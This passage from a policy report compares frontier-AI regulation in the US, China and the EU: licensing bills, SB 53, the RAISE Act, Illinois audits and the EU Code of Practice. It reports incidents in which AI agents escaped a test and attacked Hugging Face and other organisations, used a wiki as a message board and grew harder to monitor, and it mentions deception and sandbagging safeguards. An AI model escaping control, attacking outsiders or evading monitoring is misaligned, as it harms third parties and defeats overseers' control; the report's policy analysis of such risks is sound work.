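Some of the early support for licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale. Under his proposal, models would have to pass specific tests before release, and the agency could take a licence away. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had also called for a licensing regime. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included one. Opponents warned that licensing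 would cause technological stagnation. By July 2024, AI Now considered premarket enforcement of any kind "a distant prospect".

Premarket approval also faces legal obstacles. AI Now asks whether licensing would survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and how much freedom agencies have now that the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to agencies' reading of unclear laws. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), however, argues that approval would be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure would give developers enough safeguards. No court has decided whether such approval is constitutional for frontier models.

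Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. To release such a system to outsiders, a developer would have to take part in the programme and, if asked, hand over material such as the system's code, training data and weights. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day.

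The bill would ban the release of untested systems, but it isn't premarket approval, because it sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a model over its test results. A developer that cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and still release the model. The bill's definition of deployment also excludes use within the company. Licensing might come later, since within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing.

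The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the latest action as the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote in September, after AI agents had broken into public websites. But the speaker signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. On 30 September, Hawley again called for AI regulation at a Senate hearing, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). By then he was also preparing a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents.

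The White House briefly seemed willing to go further than the senators. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in a discussion of models like Mythos that officials were studying an order under which models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, that standard would have put the burden of proof on developers, but it didn't specify what they would have to prove or how sure the government would have to be.

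The idea lasted about two weeks. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then postponed it that afternoon. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed on 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Fortune (2026), but it rules out a new licensing scheme. Ten days later, the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, so the decision was still not entirely up to developers.

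### China's filing system

China already requires something close to premarket approval, though it calls the process filing. Article 17 of its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, applies to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. In practice, a provincial office examines the application before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision, and the service can't open to the public until it has cleared the process. The authorities can also order a provider to suspend a service later.

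The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model and use it internally without filing it, so China has no equivalent of the first gate in *Certified Safe*.

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, and the committee that drafted it isn't a regulator, but regulators refer to its specifications when they enforce the AI rules. A summary by Tech Jacks Solutions gives these pass marks:

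| Test | Question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Legitimate questions it should answer | at least 500 | 300 | refuses no more than 5% |

Without the second test, a model could pass by refusing everything. Providers also need a wider bank of test questions covering 31 categories of risk.

These are numerical thresholds, which most developers' frameworks lack, but they are lenient. A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. If the 300 questions were a random sample of what users might ask, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the model answers fewer than about 1 in 13 such questions. Even if the failure rate were exactly 5% and failures were independent, someone who asked 14 forbidden questions would have about an even chance of getting at least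 one answer. A government might tolerate that for insults or political remarks, but it would be unlikely to tolerate it for instructions on making a weapon.

The standard mainly tests content. Its risk categories include threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, its translation of a 2024 draft, that the draft focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. In its introduction to the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

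China's experience shows that a government can require permission for public AI services without stopping a large industry from growing. It provides much less evidence that officials can judge whether a model will deceive its users or attack a computer network. The example model could pass both tests in the table even if it regularly deleted customers' records, because neither test involves carrying out a task.

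### The example model

Suppose the United States creates an agency with the FDA's powers, and the agency requires 95% confidence that the example model fails seriously in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. The developer bears the burden of proof and needs about 30,000 trials without a serious failure, but it submits only 3,000. The agency therefore refuses the model, even though it hasn't found the model dangerous. If the agency counts those 3,000 trials, the developer must run about 27,000 more without a serious failure.

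If the model failed once during those trials, it would need to complete about 47,000 in total without a second failure. The agency should decide in advance whether to allow this extension. If it planned for 30,000 trials and then let developers continue after one failure, a model exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Drug trials normally fix their size and end points beforehand to avoid this kind of error.

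The agency also has to decide whether an updated model needs new trials. If it treats each monthly update as a new product, the developer needs 360,000 clean trials a year. If it accepts the old results, it has to be confident that the update did not make failures more common.

Suppose the extra testing takes 30 days, during which customers would have run 10 million tasks a day. If the gain is $0.10 a task and the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the delay saves society $270 million. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the delay costs society $15 million. The agency can't tell which rate is correct until the testing is done.

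An agency that weighed benefits as the FDA does might instead count the additional $1.90 users could gain from each task. It might then set the limit at 1 in 500 and approve the model based on the original 3,000 trials.

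## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

No American state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws instead. Under these laws a developer still chooses its own threshold and judges its own models, but it must publish its safety framework, report on new models and keep to what it published. The state can enforce these commitments, which were previously voluntary.

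*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's law. AI changes so fast that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law should produce the evidence needed to write better rules. Because developers have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and has public bodies check their claims.

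### What California's SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

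The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude attacks in which a hacker uses a model but directs each step, although such attacks were part of the danger that kept Mythos Preview off the market.

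A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including:

- the capability thresholds it uses and how it tests for them
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting round the company's oversight

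The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer that does very little outside testing can apparently comply by describing that testing.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. The summary, which can be part of a system card, must include the results and describe the part outside evaluators played. If this rule had applied in 2025, Google and xAI could not lawfully have published their safety reports weeks after releasing a covered model. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

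Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

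Under SB 53, employees who work on these risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority without showing that the company broke a rule, and the developer may not punish them for it. This partly helps the employee described earlier who believes that company policy permits a dangerous release, though an engineer with no safety duties lacks the same protection. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law sets no comparably exact burden of proof or confidence threshold for the safety of a model.

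Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or report, making a materially false statement, or breaking its own framework. Good faith can excuse a false statement, but the law has no such exception for breaking the framework.

None of these provisions requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The developer can publish its report and release the model at the same time, and no official has to respond. The Office of Emergency Services cannot block or recall a model. California's legislature decided what the law covers, but the developer sets the risk threshold, chooses most of the evidence and decides whether the model meets the threshold.

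### The release bans that lawmakers dropped

California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from offering such a model for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down fully and to undergo an independent audit every year.

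The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Under both bills, the developer would have made the first judgement and could have released the model without asking permission, so neither was premarket approval. But a state could have challenged that judgement in court, where a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, a court normally considers only whether the developer followed its own rules and described them truthfully. Removing the ban therefore gave the decision about how much risk is acceptable back to the developer.

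| Law | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | yes | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as first passed | yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | no | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | no | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's law | no | $1 million, then $3 million |

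Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before signing SB 53. Kiowa County Press quotes his objections that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous". The second objection also applies to some extent to SB 53, which uses the same computing power threshold. But a badly chosen threshold does less damage when developers above it must publish a document than when they risk a ban.

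After the veto, a state working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles without backing any particular bill and supplied the idea of "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that several states' bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that technology industry pressure weakened SB 53 and that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions.

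### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment also removed the act's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, as Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes. Unlike California, New York also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports on them, though the office has no say in whether a model is released. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so the office may build expertise faster than a prosecutor who looks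 at AI only when something has gone wrong.

According to Dougherty (2026), the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 is the first in the country to require annual audits by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it otherwise closely mirrors the laws in California and New York. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't become compulsory until a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins explain that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

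The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. This makes the AI audits sound a little more rigorous than they are, because accountants check a company's books against standards the company did not write, whereas an AI auditor will check much of a developer's conduct against the developer's own framework.

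Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each, so KPMG (2026) suggests that the laws could become a national standard in practice.

### SB 53's first year

The first alleged breach of California's law came within about five weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for such a model. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

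OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already scored highest in the world on tests of independent work.

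The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could amend. Violations are harder to prove when a developer's framework is vague. Still, without the law, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise.

A larger gap appeared in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, partly because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show deception and a materially higher risk of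 catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Faster or broader reporting would solve only part of the problem. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. An official who learns of an escape two weeks later may want the agents' full activity logs, which the developer may no longer have.

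Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but they want California to build independent testing, collect enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law. The public can't yet judge how well the confidential reporting works, because the Office of Emergency Services' annual summaries of incidents don't begin until 2027.

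### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and broader laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

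Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. These laws offer that remedy, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines. Complying with SB 53 would not protect the company, since the statute leaves duties under other laws in place.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem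 every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

A court could decide the deception claim without saying how safe a model must be. It need only compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company did, much as it would under SB 53. For the nuisance claim, California courts ask whether an interference is substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. A judge who found a nuisance would then have to specify what OpenAI must do, such as testing models' hacking skills only on machines with no route to the internet, or having staff watch long runs as they happen.

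Such an order would be the first court ruling on what safeguards are adequate for frontier AI testing. It would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably study it. The court could also reject the nuisance theory, or the parties could settle before it rules.

Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. The total is hard to predict because the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as violations by both defendants, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead.

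The suit concerns experimental models that OpenAI had not released. An agency that approved only public releases would not have examined these models before the attack. *Certified Safe* proposes a gate before training, which would have given officials a chance to inspect the test environment.

### The federal order against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage such laws. Under the order, states whose AI rules conflict with national policy risk lawsuits and the loss of federal funding, and disclosure requirements are among the rules that officials should examine. But an executive order can't repeal a state law or stop a legislature from passing one. Congress could override state laws by statute, and some members have proposed doing so.

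The threat has had mixed results. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation, but the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois still stand. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. In August 2026 KPMG still listed a federal challenge as a risk to state AI laws, so developers can't be sure that the three will last.

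### A developer that keeps to a lax threshold

Disclosure laws work best against a company that breaks its promises, and less well against an honest company with low standards. Suppose a developer publishes a rule that it will release any model unless it adds more than ten percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. The developer tests its new model carefully, estimates that it adds nine points, publishes the result and releases the model. At that rate, the model would be more likely than not to cause an attack within eight years.

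The developer has apparently complied with SB 53, because it described its threshold, followed it and told the truth. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is": a company may pick any safety plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is truthful about it. The Illinois audit would not help, because the auditor would find that the company had done what it promised.

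The law can penalise a developer for setting itself a strict limit. A developer that promises to stay below one percentage point and reaches two may have to pay a fine, while a competitor that reaches nine without breaking its own commitments does not. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend looser limits or phrases such as "may consider", which were already common in frameworks before SB 53. A developer can also change an inconvenient limit, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

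Publication still puts some pressure on developers, because customers can go elsewhere, employees can object, and legislators can see which company needs a stricter rule. Someone harmed by the model could use the published threshold in court to show that the developer knew about the risk and accepted it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument where harms are small enough to learn from, but transparency offers little protection against a first disaster that kills thousands of people. Lawmakers could deal with the worst cases by setting a maximum risk and letting developers set stricter limits themselves.

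### The example model

Suppose the example model was trained with enough computing power, and its developer has enough revenue, for SB 53 to apply in full. The developer must publish a framework, but can leave out its limit of one serious failure in 500 tasks. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and customers run 10 million tasks a day, the failures cost $1 billion every 100 days. SB 53 doesn't count that as catastrophic, because the damage comes from a million separate incidents.

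If a state extended its disclosure law to routine failures, the developer would publish its limit of 1 in 500, report 3,000 trials without a failure and release the model lawfully. If it had promised 1 in 10,000, releasing the model on the same evidence would violate its framework and could cost it up to $1 million, about two days' profit after it pays its share of the cost of failures.

If two trials had failed, the developer could still loosen its limit to 1 in 450 and release the model the same day, but it would have to publish the change and justify it. Customers could work out that a model at the new limit would cause about $2.22 of harm per task, of which they and bystanders would bear about $2.11. Customers who gain less than that per task could refuse to buy the model, but bystanders would have no such choice.

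## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, like American disclosure laws, lets a developer set its own safety threshold and release a model without permission. But the Act requires the developer to justify that threshold to a public authority, which can challenge it later and can order the model off the market. Under the American laws, a developer can set a lax threshold and comply by keeping to it.

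The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the number of people using the models or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

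The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, it said the model was not at the frontier. Such a declaration alone does not exempt a developer from these duties. An exception will sometimes be justified, because the Act measures a model's capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, while the computing threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained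 with slightly more than 10^25 operations may now be far behind the best.

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how sure the developer must be.

### From identifying risks to reporting them

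The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it at the European Commission's invitation, and the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps a developer must take before releasing a model. A developer that follows them has good but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

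The developer first identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A developer that signs the Code must also look for systemic risks beyond the fixed list, such as threats to critical infrastructure. It cannot choose to leave out the risks on the list. Anthropic's own framework has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, but both companies signed the Code and so have to assess both risks.

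Next, the developer tests the model and estimates each risk. Its testers should try at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities, and should guard against sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers need at least 20 working days for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty. The risk estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

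The developer then compares the results with its acceptance criteria, its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four fixed risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a developer might set one tier for models that can help a trained biologist and a higher one for models that can help a beginner. It must explain which safeguards each tier requires and why they would keep the risk acceptable.

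Developers that define these tiers in advance can still loosen a limit to suit a particular release, but not without the regulator finding out. CSET considers defining them in advance critical because it stops developers from making such adjustments, which is a little too optimistic. A developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before a release, but the Code doesn't expressly forbid it to amend the framework after that. It would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days.

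The developer must also leave a safety margin, which many company frameworks lack. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't give a size. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 60 on a test and earlier tests of this kind have underestimated models by up to eight points, a sensible developer would act as if the tier began at 52.

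The developer can go ahead with development, internal use or release only if it judges that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code makes no exception for a developer in a close race with a careless competitor, the case in which Anthropic no longer promises to pause. A company could try to include competitors' behaviour in its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify that to the AI Office.

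Finally, the developer sends the Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that conclusion, how the developer reached its decision and what part outsiders played. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test so that officials can see what the model did. The developer can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it has given the Office an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith.

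| Step | What the developer decides | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | which risks to add to the fixed four | supply information that the developer must consider |
| Testing | the tests, the outside evaluators and the estimate | ask for more samples, or evaluate the model itself |
| Acceptance criteria | how much risk is acceptable | challenge the justification |
| Safety margin | its size | challenge whether it is large enough |
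| Decision to proceed | whether to release | nothing in advance; it can seek restrictions or a recall later |
| Model Report | the argument, within a set outline | read it and ask questions, but it need not approve it |

The developer still has duties after release. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. If a planned change to a model would undermine the case for its safety, the developer must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

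Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

### Who signed the Code

The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same commitments about releasing a dangerous model as the full signatories but must meet the transparency and copyright duties in its own way. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

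A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. It must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned that it may face more requests for information. Signing also has a financial advantage, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Specific steps, such as leaving a safety margin, may be harder to enforce against a company like Meta that hasn't signed, because the Office would have to argue that the Act's general duty to assess and reduce risk requires them.

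### What the AI Office can do

KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), from a German site that covers AI, lists four main powers:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand the access they need.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
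4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model during an inquiry.

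The Office can evaluate a model only when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can require safeguards based on that evaluation only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. Before issuing an order, it would normally hold a structured dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The developer has to justify its release from the start, but if the evidence is inconclusive, the model normally stays on sale while the Office investigates.

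The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Under draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help a small office with a complicated case, but a fine imposed eight years after a model's release does little to protect people from it.

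Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these powers. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What the Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

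More than 30 companies received requests, according to KIberblick, most of them not yet in informal contact with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to it. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, and a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. On 11 September he told journalists that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

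The Commission then turned to the summer's more serious incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

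*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had gone on to ask how many incidents there had been, which parts of the EU they had affected and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Office has therefore used only the mildest of its four main powers against the two companies, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

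Its resources may explain some of the delay. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

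### The research exemption

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail for a different reason. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the models attacked outsiders during tests. Lawyers quoted in October said this put the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

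The Commission has at least two possible replies. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the companies that the agents attacked were real, though the developers could answer that they had intended to run simulations. Second, the exemption applies to work done before a model goes on the market, so it may not protect a company that was testing a model it had already released.

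The Code's signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the lawyers are right, the EU has the same gap that an American agency would have if it approved only public releases.

### The separate rules for high-risk systems

The Act also regulates high-risk AI systems, a category that is separate from models with systemic risk and does not depend on the computing power used in training. A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets credit or helping to run a power grid. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

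The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. For most of the listed uses, the maker does the check itself, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the maker has applied official standards in full. AI in medical devices or machinery goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves an outside assessor.

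An assessment before sale can therefore still be self-certification. Under European type approval for cars, by contrast, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle.

These rules also require a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that its maker planned and documented in the first assessment don't require a new one. An agency that approved frontier models could use a similar rule to avoid treating every monthly update as a new product. The rule would work less well for abilities the developer didn't expect, since nobody can document those in advance.

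The amendments to the Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The two sets of rules can apply to the same software. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the company must assess whether the tool treats applicants properly, while the model's developer remains responsible for systemic risks. Passing that assessment provides no evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

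### Is this approval in disguise?

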